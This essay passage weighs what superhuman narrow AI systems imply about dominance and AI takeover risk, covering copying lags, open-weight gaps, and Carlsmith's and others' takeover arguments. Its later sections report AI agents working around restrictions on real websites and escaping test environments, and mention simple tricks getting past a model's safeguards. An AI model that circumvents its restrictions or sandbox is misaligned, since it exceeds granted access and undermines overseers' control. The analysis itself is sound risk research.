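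### Is the advantage delayed, or was dogfighting never the obstacle?

One explanation for the lack of military advantage from AI dogfighting is that armed forces adopt technology slowly. Javorsek said in 2020 that even a perfect system would take about ten years to put into a combat jet. On that schedule, 2026 is too early to expect results. Progress since 2020 has been steady. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had controlled an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. Air forces also have good reasons to move slowly, since a software error could kill a pilot or cause an attack on the wrong aircraft.

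The other explanation is that dogfighting skill never limited air power. The programme's own leaders partly support this view. Ryan Hefron, who managed it after Javorsek, told Defense News (2024) that the work was "not primarily about dogfighting" but about building trust in AI. DARPA had chosen the dogfight largely because it was a closed problem that AI could learn well. DARPA's *AIR* describes a follow-on programme for battles beyond visual range between groups of aircraft, which must cooperate despite incomplete information.

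I doubt that slow procurement is the whole explanation. Small companies in Ukraine got guidance software onto the battlefield within a few years because the military was losing drones every day when radio links dropped. Work is more urgent in wartime, and a $500 drone needs far less testing than a fighter jet. But air forces also had no comparable problem that a better dogfighter would have solved.

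AI-flown jets may well bring a large military advantage in the 2030s. If they do, most of it will probably come from having more aircraft, sharing sensor data and taking risks nobody would ask of a human pilot. Those benefits require an AI that can fly a fighter reliably, which AlphaDogfight helped to develop, but not one that can beat a human pilot 5–0 in a dogfight.

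## How quickly do rivals copy a superhuman system?

A superhuman system gives its owner an edge only until rivals have something as good. In Go, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, the lag between a system's public appearance and a rival with comparable performance has usually been less than a year. This measure is rough because owners often have a system for months before announcing it and may never let anyone test a rival against it.

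### Go and chess

DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero's method in October 2017 but did not release the program. A week later the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released the code for Leela Zero, which used the same method, and volunteers lent their home computers to play its training games. Facebook had far more computers and reached superhuman strength first. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, reported that their program had won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, who had unlimited time to think, and 198 of 200 games against Leela Zero. Facebook let anyone download the program six and a half months after AlphaGo Zero's paper. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, also released a trained program built on AlphaGo Zero's design, according to *Learning to Play*.

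Counting from March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, rivals took about two years to release a comparable program that anyone could download. Tencent's private program was beating leading professionals by early 2017.

The next copy was much cheaper to train. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how KataGo overtook Facebook's program after 19 days of training on about 27 graphics chips. KataGo used 1.4 chip-years of computing, compared with 74 for Facebook's program. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, training would cost about $25,000 for KataGo and $1.3 million for Facebook's program.

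KataGo trained with less computing by finishing games faster and learning more from each one. A game of Go lasts about two hundred moves but has only one result, so a program that learns from results needs many games. KataGo searched thoroughly on a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, which let it finish more games. It also learned to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board. If it lost because it had misjudged one corner, this training showed it which corner. Training to the same strength took 1.65 times as long when Wu removed the score and ownership predictions, and 1.37 times as long when he removed the mixture of fast and slow searches. Multiplying the factors for all six techniques he tested gives a saving of about nine times, which he thinks is an underestimate because the test runs lasted only two days. Better engineering probably explains some of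 the rest of the saving.

Copying took longer in chess. DeepMind described AlphaZero in December 2017, and volunteers started Leela Chess Zero a month later. In its first major tournament, in April 2018, Leela won only one of its 28 games, and that was because its opponent crashed. In May 2019 it beat Stockfish 53.5–46.5 in the final of the main engine championship. Stockfish's developers then added a small neural network of a type invented for shogi programs, and in late 2020 Stockfish beat Leela 54.5–45.5. They have since also trained Stockfish's networks on data from Leela's games. Within three years of AlphaZero's announcement, the best chess engine was a free program that combined ideas from several rival projects.

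### Proteins and weather

DeepMind revealed AlphaFold 2's results in November 2020 but did not publish the full method until the following July. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a small academic team got close to reproducing it within seven months, despite having little public information. Their program was RoseTTAFold. OpenFold followed in June 2022 and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Its developers also released its training code, which DeepMind had not done, so other scientists could retrain it for their own purposes.

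DeepMind tried harder to protect AlphaFold 3. In May 2024 it published a detailed paper but no code, and it offered the program only through a website that barred commercial use. Four months later the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 and reported that it did slightly better than AlphaFold 3 on a test of how small molecules fit into proteins (77% against 76%). Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in November and allowed commercial use, and by January 2025 ByteDance had released a third copy, Protenix. AlphaFold 3 has tended to do somewhat better than these first copies in later independent tests, but withholding the code delayed DeepMind's rivals by only months.

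In weather forecasting, several groups achieved similar results at almost the same time. Nvidia's FourCastNet came close to the accuracy of ECMWF's physical model in February 2022. Huawei reported that November that Pangu-Weather had beaten the ECMWF model. DeepMind reported the same for GraphCast seven weeks later, too soon to have copied Huawei, so the two must have been working at the same time. ECMWF had its own experimental AI model by October 2023. In December 2025 the US weather service began running its own retrained version of GraphCast.

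| First system | Comparable rival | Lag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 | 6 months | Tian and Zitnick: 14–0 against top professionals |
| AlphaZero at chess, December 2017 | Leela Chess Zero, May 2019 | 17 months | Beat Stockfish in a championship final |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold, June 2021 | 7 months | Epoch AI: close to AlphaFold 2 |
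| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | OpenFold, June 2022 | 19 months | Developers' tests: equal accuracy |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Chai-1, September 2024 | 4 months | Developers' tests: 77% against 76% |
| Pangu-Weather, November 2022 | GraphCast, December 2022 | Under 2 months | Both beat ECMWF's physical model |

The systems in the table are all famous, and many people wanted to copy them. Systems that their owners kept quiet about would not appear, so the table probably makes copying look faster than it usually is.

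### Why copying is fast

Most of these rivals had a detailed paper to work from. They also had the data they needed, since Go programs generate their own by playing themselves and the archives of protein structures and past weather are public.

RoseTTAFold's team had no paper explaining DeepMind's method, but it knew that the problem was solvable and roughly how DeepMind had solved it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first one did. Similarly, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without publishing the method, and DeepSeek released a comparable model 130 days later. Epoch AI guesses that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much computing power, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

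Rivals can also copy a language model by asking it a large number of questions and training their own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this with its model Claude. However, a small model can't learn everything this way. On a test of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 71.5%. Of two models trained on its answers, the larger scored 62.1% and the smaller, about a twentieth the size, scored 33.8%.

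People carry knowledge between companies too. In 2024 Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium and two traders who had moved there, alleging that the traders had taken a secret strategy for trading Indian options. The strategy had reportedly earned Jane Street about $1 billion in 2023. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the claim was true.

### What protects a lead

Ben Cottier, who has studied how language models spread, cites research suggesting that owners can slow diffusion considerably if training is expensive and they don't release the trained model. Otherwise, they have to keep their methods secret. In Go, neither protection lasted long, because DeepMind published its methods and KataGo made training cheap. Other domains have barriers that remain even after the methods are published.

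**Users.** A rival that copies Twitter's published ranking code still lacks Twitter's users and their years of clicks and replies. When Meta launched its competitor Threads in July 2023, 100 million people signed up within five days, largely because they could join with their Instagram accounts. A company with its own network can therefore copy a platform far more easily than a start-up can. User data may also protect makers of general AI. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

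Trading firms keep their best methods private. Renaissance, for example, has kept the methods of its Medallion fund secret for decades. Wu published KataGo, a Go program, while working at the trading firm Jane Street. Giving it away cost the firm nothing, whereas publishing a profitable trading model would have destroyed much of that model's value.

Public structures were enough to copy AlphaFold, but drug companies hold many structures and binding measurements that they have never published. Isomorphic Labs uses such data from its partners. Its competitors can respond by pooling their own data. In 2025, AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and others began training a version of OpenFold on their private structures without showing them to one another.

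A rival that copies a chip layout program still needs somewhere to make the chips, and only a few companies can manufacture the most advanced ones. Armed forces can classify their results, as American officials did with the outcome of the F-16 dogfights. Classification hides how good a system is but doesn't stop others from building one. In June 2021, ten months after AlphaDogfight, Chinese state media reported that an AI had shot down an experienced pilot in a simulator.

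### How far behind are the copies of general models?

The clearest measure for general AI compares closed models, which people can use only through the owner's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each major open model's release date with that of the first public closed model to score at least as high on a combined index. When the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November 2026, it was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until the next open release. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

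Other broad estimates are similar. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. But *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. Developers may have tuned open models to the public tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives the longest estimate, that open models have always been 6–18 months behind.

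In cybersecurity, open-weight models' lag behind closed models has shrunk and perhaps grown again. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 6–10 months for most of 2025 and 4–7 months in mid-2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing centre, CAISI, gives a similar figure for a Chinese model that AISI also tested. It matches the model's hacking skill to that of a closed model released four months earlier, and its general ability to that of one released six months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) puts the lag at 6–7 months, using a different index to assess the model's successor, GLM-5.3. Closed models had made an unusually large jump that April, which may explain why the lag was no shorter.

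All these figures start from the day a closed model became public. If its owner had been using it privately for three months, a public lag of three months would mean a real lag of six. Rivals have unreleased models too, so the gap between the best private models could be longer or shorter than the public one.

Catching up is also easier than overtaking. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and doubts that copying can fully make up for a difference that large. A company that copies a finished model may still need a few months to train its own, while the leader keeps improving. Open models can therefore stay close behind for years without taking the lead.

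### Does fast copying prevent dominance?

If rivals can match any system within months, it is tempting to conclude that no owner could ever get far enough ahead to dominate the others. This depends on how much progress the leader makes in those months. If the leader's ability doubles every D months and the lag is L months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. With open models 4.4 months behind, closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed the same, they could complete tasks 21 times as long. The lag would probably shrink too, because rivals would also be working faster, but it might not shrink in proportion if they had to wait for chips and data centres. Epoch AI says that leading companies can run more of the best AI systems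 to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead even if the difference in computing power stayed fixed.

A short lead can also have lasting effects. In 1866 Prussian soldiers could reload their rifles lying down, while most Austrian soldiers had to stand. Prussia won the war in seven weeks, helped by better organisation and tactics. Austria began adopting similar rifles the next year, but it never regained its influence in Germany. By contrast, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, longer than any lag in the table, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe. The US had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and was unwilling to start another war. The length of a lead is therefore a poor guide to its effects unless we also know what its holder could do with it and would be willing to do.

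Copying a system does not give a rival the owner's other resources, such as chips. A rival with the same model but a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies. This hardly matters for a Go program, since one copy is enough to beat anyone, but it would matter a great deal for a model that does research or writes software.

Fast copying also spreads dangerous abilities along with useful ones. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find security flaws and build complete attacks on its own. The company gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find such flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

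Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, Z.ai, but they acknowledge that the model can help defenders. AISI points out that a developer can't withdraw an open model or monitor how people use it, and that users can remove its safeguards.

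The defenders' head start was therefore about five months. That was long enough to find thousands of flaws, but a flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned those fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

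## Do the narrow cases tell us anything about general AI that acts on its own?

If a program can be better at chess than every human for almost thirty years and still control nothing outside chess, perhaps a superhuman general AI would be fairly harmless too. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses chess programs as a preview of general AI in this way. AlphaZero could easily beat all of humanity combined, and the lesson drawn is that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". Written out as premises, the argument from the cases is:

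1. AI systems have been superhuman in several domains, some of them for decades.
2. None of these systems gained power for itself, and obstacles outside the domain usually limited what its owner gained.
3. General AI would resemble these systems in whatever determines how much power a skill brings.
4. Superhuman general AI would therefore probably not gain much power either.

The claims about the past are broadly right, although AI chip layout is probably not superhuman and ad targeting has made its owners very powerful. The problem is assuming that general AI would be similar.

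### What the narrow systems lacked

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the kind of AI that he thinks could take power from people. It would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, political or military strategy, hacking and persuasion. It would also make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world good enough to represent what it could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls this last property strategic awareness. For example, the system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

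Carlsmith counts AlphaGo and AlphaZero as planners because they choose moves by looking ahead. But AlphaGo's model of the world contains only a Go board, so none of its plans could involve controlling a bank account, a data centre or the engineer who might switch it off. Skill at Go also brings little power. Playing a thousand times better would not have given AlphaGo strategic awareness or a powerful skill.

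Most of the commercially useful narrow systems don't plan. AlphaFold, for example, just produces a set of coordinates. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards an outcome in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Excellent predictors will make similar predictions because there is only one reality to predict, but excellent steerers may aim for completely different outcomes. AlphaFold, the weather models and the programs that forecast share prices or clicks are mainly predictors. AlphaGo and the dogfighting agent Falco do steer, but AlphaGo controls only stones on a board and Falco controls only simulated jets.

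A system without aims in the world also does nothing to protect itself. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Facebook's ranking program rewarded political outrage for years, but it did not resist when engineers changed its weights. The problem would have been very different if the program had understood what they were doing and had a reason to stop them.

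The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and each has a related ability in narrow AI. The uses in this table mostly follow *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter.

| Superpower | Use in gaining control | Closest narrow case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own abilities | Chip layout | Small savings at best |
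| Strategy | Reaching distant goals despite opposition | Chess and Go | Wins on the board |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping control | Feeds and adverts | Large revenues, small shifts in opinion |
| Hacking | Stealing money and computers | Automated bug-finding | Better defences |
| Technology research | Developing military technology | AlphaFold | More research on neglected proteins |
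| Economic productivity | Earning money | Trading programs | Fortunes for a few owners |

The hacking example comes from *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan 2026, Knight First Amendment Institute). Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs until something breaks, have been superhuman at finding security flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to their own systems than attackers did, so the tools mainly strengthened defence.

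No narrow system had several of these superpowers at once, although they are much more useful together. A trading program can't spend its profits on computers, hire a lobbyist or break into a rival's network. According to the reading-group summary, some narrow skills could produce others, since an AI that was very good at AI research might build the social skills it lacked. A system can't use skill at Go or at predicting protein structures to build other skills in this way.

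*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues, however, that AI could win a contest for control without being better than people at everything, just as Stockfish beats people who understand some positions better than it does.

### How much should the cases change anyone's mind?

Compare two views. On the takeover view, a general AI much cleverer than people, acting on its own, would probably gain a great deal of control that nobody had given it. On the limits view, obstacles outside the system would prevent this. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence:

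new odds = old odds × P(evidence if takeover view is right) / P(evidence if limits view is right)

For illustration, this calculation treats the limits view and the takeover view as equally likely at the start. If the limits view is right, the assumed chance that narrow systems such as Stockfish would have no power of their own is 99%. If the takeover view is right, the chance is still very high, say 95%, because people who fear general AI don't expect a chess program to seize power. Seeing that these systems have no power of their own changes the odds of the takeover view from 1 to 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so its probability falls from 50% to 49%.

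Counting more systems adds little evidence, because the same explanation (no aims or actions outside the task) covers all seven domains. The right probability is therefore much closer to 49% than to the 43% we would get by treating the domains as independent evidence.

The bottlenecks that held back the effects of AlphaFold and the weather models are better evidence. If finding bottlenecks like these is 80% likely under the limits view and 50% likely under the takeover view, even odds between the two views shift to 0.50/0.80, and the probability of the takeover view falls from 50% to about 38%.

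All these percentages are invented, and the last pair is open to dispute. Someone who believes that a general AI could get around obstacles that stop a narrow one might expect the same bottlenecks in the narrow cases, in which case the evidence shouldn't change their view. Still, the example shows that we can learn something from the narrow cases about the limits outside a system, but almost nothing about what a system would do if it had aims of its own.

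A test on a general agent would be far more informative. Suppose a general agent spends a year with internet access and some money. The chance that it gains significant control nobody granted it might be 60% if the takeover view is right and 10% if the limits view is right. If we start by giving each view a 50% probability, the probability of the takeover view rises to 86% if the agent gains such control and falls to 31% if it doesn't. So the takeover view makes predictions that could turn out wrong, even though chess can't test them.

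### Would people with narrow AI be able to keep up?

Barak and Edelman accept that future AI may far surpass people at most cognitive work, but they argue that its rivals would be people with powerful AI tools, not people alone. Grace makes a similar point about art. An AI agent that looked incredibly fast compared with an artist in 2015 might be hardly faster than an artist using the image generators of 2022.

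Barak and Edelman classify AI systems by how far ahead their goals lie. A short-term system produces something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term system follows a strategy for years that nobody can judge with confidence until it has played out. For people to lose control, long-term AI would have to be so much more useful that any company or country using only short-term AI fell far behind.

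Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one with an AI chief executive and the other with a human chief executive and AI advisers. The advisers have to explain their recommendations in terms the human can check. For example, they might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The AI chief executive could follow a strategy with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after working through a huge number of possible replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would be much better in practice, because unpredictable people upset elaborate plans.

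They also think it would be hard to train AI to carry out long-term strategies. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. About 37% of attempts would get through 100 steps, but only one in 23,000 would get through 1,000. The system would therefore rarely get useful feedback on a long strategy.

If Barak and Edelman are right, the narrow cases are quite reassuring, since AlphaFold, the weather models and fuzzers all made people more capable. But chess provides a warning. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how the human role shrank in "advanced chess", where each player could use an engine. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the engine's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial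 as clicking on the wrong square. Barak and Edelman note that there seems to have been no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero, presumably because the humans had become unnecessary.

This shows that a human-machine team can be the best player in the world for a while and then become pointless. It doesn't refute what they say about strategy, because winning a chess game is a short-term goal by their definition.

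They also seem to treat strategy too much like forecasting when they argue about long horizons. A manager can do well over ten years without foreseeing them, because plans can change as events unfold. Suppose an AI-run company never looks more than three months ahead, but its decisions make it grow 2% more per quarter than an otherwise identical competitor. After ten years it will be 2.2 times as large as the competitor.

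AI has also been getting better at longer tasks, despite the problem of distant rewards. METR's time horizon measures how long a task models can complete. If it kept growing as it has since March 2025, it would go from 27 hours to 2,000, roughly a working year, in a little over two years. However, METR measured this on tasks with checkable answers, and running a company is not such a task. The extrapolation is therefore weak evidence about an AI chief executive, but it does count against the idea that AI can learn to do only short tasks.

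### Can more capability overcome the limits outside the system?

Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the limits on AI come from outside the technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, after a long series of other steps. Someone has to turn a model into a reliable product, users have to learn how to use it, and organisations or laws may have to change. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious. They don't expect self-improving AI to become superintelligent, because a better technical design can't remove these obstacles. According to Wladawsky-Berger, they expect people and organisations to stay in control, and controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

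Radiology, one of their best examples, began as a narrow case. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan points to projections that the profession will grow for decades. He adds that this doesn't seem to be because anyone has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI.

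Narayanan and Kapoor also think chess is misleading because few tasks leave so much room to improve on human performance. Chess depends on computation, which people are bad at. Medical research often needs knowledge that only experiments, not more computation, can provide. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

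The prediction about forecasting may be tested soon. Language models have overtaken the median member of the public in the Forecasting Research Institute's contests, and the institute projects that they will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. That would still fall short of clearly beating a trained team with good software. In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was often more persuasive than people in short online debates when it had some personal information about its opponent. But people lose nothing by agreeing with a debating point, so this doesn't show that AI can talk them into harming themselves.

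The narrow cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bottlenecks, but they may be a poor guide to what happens when AI removes many bottlenecks. For example, a project might have ten steps that each take a month.

| Steps that AI makes instant | Time left | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 months | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 5 months | 2 times |
| 9 | 1 month | 10 times |

A narrow system handles one step of a project, and its effect is so small that people may barely notice it. A general system might handle step after step, and most of the speedup would come from the last few steps it took over. Suppose a project has ten steps that each take a month. Making the first step instant cuts the total from ten months to nine. Making a ninth step instant also saves one month, but it cuts the total from two months to one, which doubles the speed of the project. Disappointing results from narrow AI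 are therefore compatible with very large effects from general AI.

How much general AI could speed up a project then depends on how many of the obstacles are cognitive work. Designing a clinical trial, writing the application to a regulator and retraining staff are largely thinking and communicating. General AI can help with those, just as it already helps with more of chip design than AlphaChip did. But it can't shorten the wait to see whether a patient's cancer returns within five years. It also can't guarantee permission, because a regulator or voter can refuse even when the work is excellent. If one month of a ten-month project is unavoidable, the project can never be more than ten times as fast.

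Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their argument about slow adoption applies to AI's economic effects but not to misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. A criminal can use AI against a hospital that may need years to introduce its own system. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore base their case about misuse on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and call for heavy investment in defence. This suggests that power to do damage could grow much faster than power that depends on cooperation.

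Patel thinks training AI to be good at tasks like coding is only weakly connected to political power, but he sees no reason why a digital mind couldn't have the skills and drives of a successful politician.

### Does general AI have to be an agent?

The engineer Eric Drexler gave another reason to take the narrow cases seriously. In a 2019 report, he proposed that general AI could take the form of many services instead of a single agent. One service might design circuits, another might translate, and others might develop new services. Together they could do almost anything, but none would have goals beyond its task. If general AI came in this form, AlphaFold would be a good precedent for it.

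Carlsmith takes this seriously and expects many AI systems without plans or strategic awareness to exist alongside any that have them. But he also shows how services can combine into an agent. One system generates business plans, another predicts how much money each would make, a third predicts whether a panel of judges would consider each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. The combined system pursues the goal of making the company rich within the law, even though none of its parts does so individually. The advantage of this design is that people can do some of the steps, such as the legal and ethical check, though they may come under pressure to stop if they slow everything down.

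Drexler thought agents could be harmful. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his later remark that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

According to *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, an older version of the disagreement began in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a charity evaluator, criticised researchers for neglecting the difference between tool AI and agent AI. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it finds and displays the best route, but the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought general AI would probably work like this by default.

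Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, gives two reasons why tools tend to become agents. The first is economic. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the process. As the program gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so competitors gain more by removing the person. Users also mostly want results. For example, they would rather be driven somewhere than get excellent directions.

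The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, run an experiment to settle a question, or think longer about a hard case. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only give advice.

This proof assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back, and much of the worry about agents is that they may not learn this. A customer may reasonably prefer a slightly worse tool that can't do anything unexpected. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters could slow the move to agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Since 2025 the market has mostly moved as he expected, with the leading companies all selling models that browse websites, write and run code, and work for hours without help. But weather forecasting and protein structure prediction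 have done very well without agency, so the pressure clearly varies between tasks.

Carlsmith urges caution in predicting which tasks will need agents. He thinks people have often been wrong to argue that a machine will need an ability because humans use it for the same task, as many experts did about chess. He would be substantially reassured if agents turned out not to be especially useful.

Even a capable agent doesn't necessarily act for itself. If it pursues its owner's goals and stops when told to, its abilities add to the owner's power. Agency makes it possible for a system to gain power of its own, but whether it tries depends on the goals it learned in training.

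### What have general models done so far?

The leading models of 2026 come much closer to Carlsmith's description than any narrow system did. They are superhuman at some parts of mathematics and computer security, they carry out long plans, and they can discuss what more computing power would do for them. It is harder to tell whether they use that understanding when they plan. They are still not the fully independent, much cleverer AI that the takeover view is about, but their record is more relevant than that of chess engines.

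#### Weaknesses in cryptography

A weakness in encryption can give enormous leverage, because a few mathematical methods protect bank transfers, private messages and government secrets worldwide. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, with guidance from human experts, took only weeks to find two weaknesses in an old form of RSA encryption.

A month later, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) did not announce a pause, but it said they had restricted access to the findings and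 were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

Most of the new power seems to have gone to the models' owners. Two private companies had knowledge that the NSA wanted to control, and the agency reportedly made a request rather than giving an order. But the companies had already brought their findings to the government, which could still pass laws or use other powers if requests failed. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the models gained any say over what happened to the findings.

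The advantage may not last. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

#### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is more than a quarter of what Meta earned from advertising in the same period. Anthropic sells the same few models to programmers, lawyers, scientists and many others, so the figure is good evidence that generality can be worth a lot of money.

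The owner collects this money, as Grace expected, and the models receive no wages. But Anthropic can't keep all of it. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts. It has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Chip and data-centre suppliers therefore stand to receive a large share of what its models earn, and Anthropic's power depends on its revenue continuing to grow.

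#### AI that speeds up AI research

METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

This is much stronger feedback than chip layout has produced. At twice the pace, a company makes an extra year's worth of progress every year, whereas AlphaChip's power savings were worth perhaps nine days of growth in computing. But one measurement of the current pace can't show whether this is a runaway process.

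Here too, the owner gained most. Anthropic got a faster research programme and decided how much outsiders could learn about it. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers speed up. The models now do part of the work of building their successors, which no game-playing program ever did. An AI with aims of its own could use that position to influence the aims of later models. For now, the models hold that position because Anthropic gives them the work. The company could stop doing so, though this would increasingly slow its own progress.

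#### Unintended actions on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

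These incidents bear directly on whether a system can gain control that nobody has granted it. The agents reached further than their developer intended, which no chess engine could have done. But they did so while doing ordinary tasks, and Anthropic could end the problem in its evaluations by cutting the connection.

Yudkowsky and Soares would see this as part of a trend. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another part of their book's supplement, they argue that training AI to be more effective also makes it more driven. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. A less alarming explanation is that the models have learned to finish tasks and to treat restrictions as another obstacle. That would still be a problem, since a model that works around restrictions can gain access it shouldn't have without any desire for power.

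The incidents count somewhat in favour of the takeover view. To use illustrative numbers again, if they were 60% likely under the takeover view and 40% likely under the limits view, they would raise the probability of the takeover view from 38% back up to 48%, undoing most of the effect of the bottlenecks. An agent that hid its access or tried to keep it would be much stronger evidence.

Governments now have a reason to intervene. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue rate. But the Commission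 first has to find out what happened, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the EU's reporting rules could leave similar incidents unreported.
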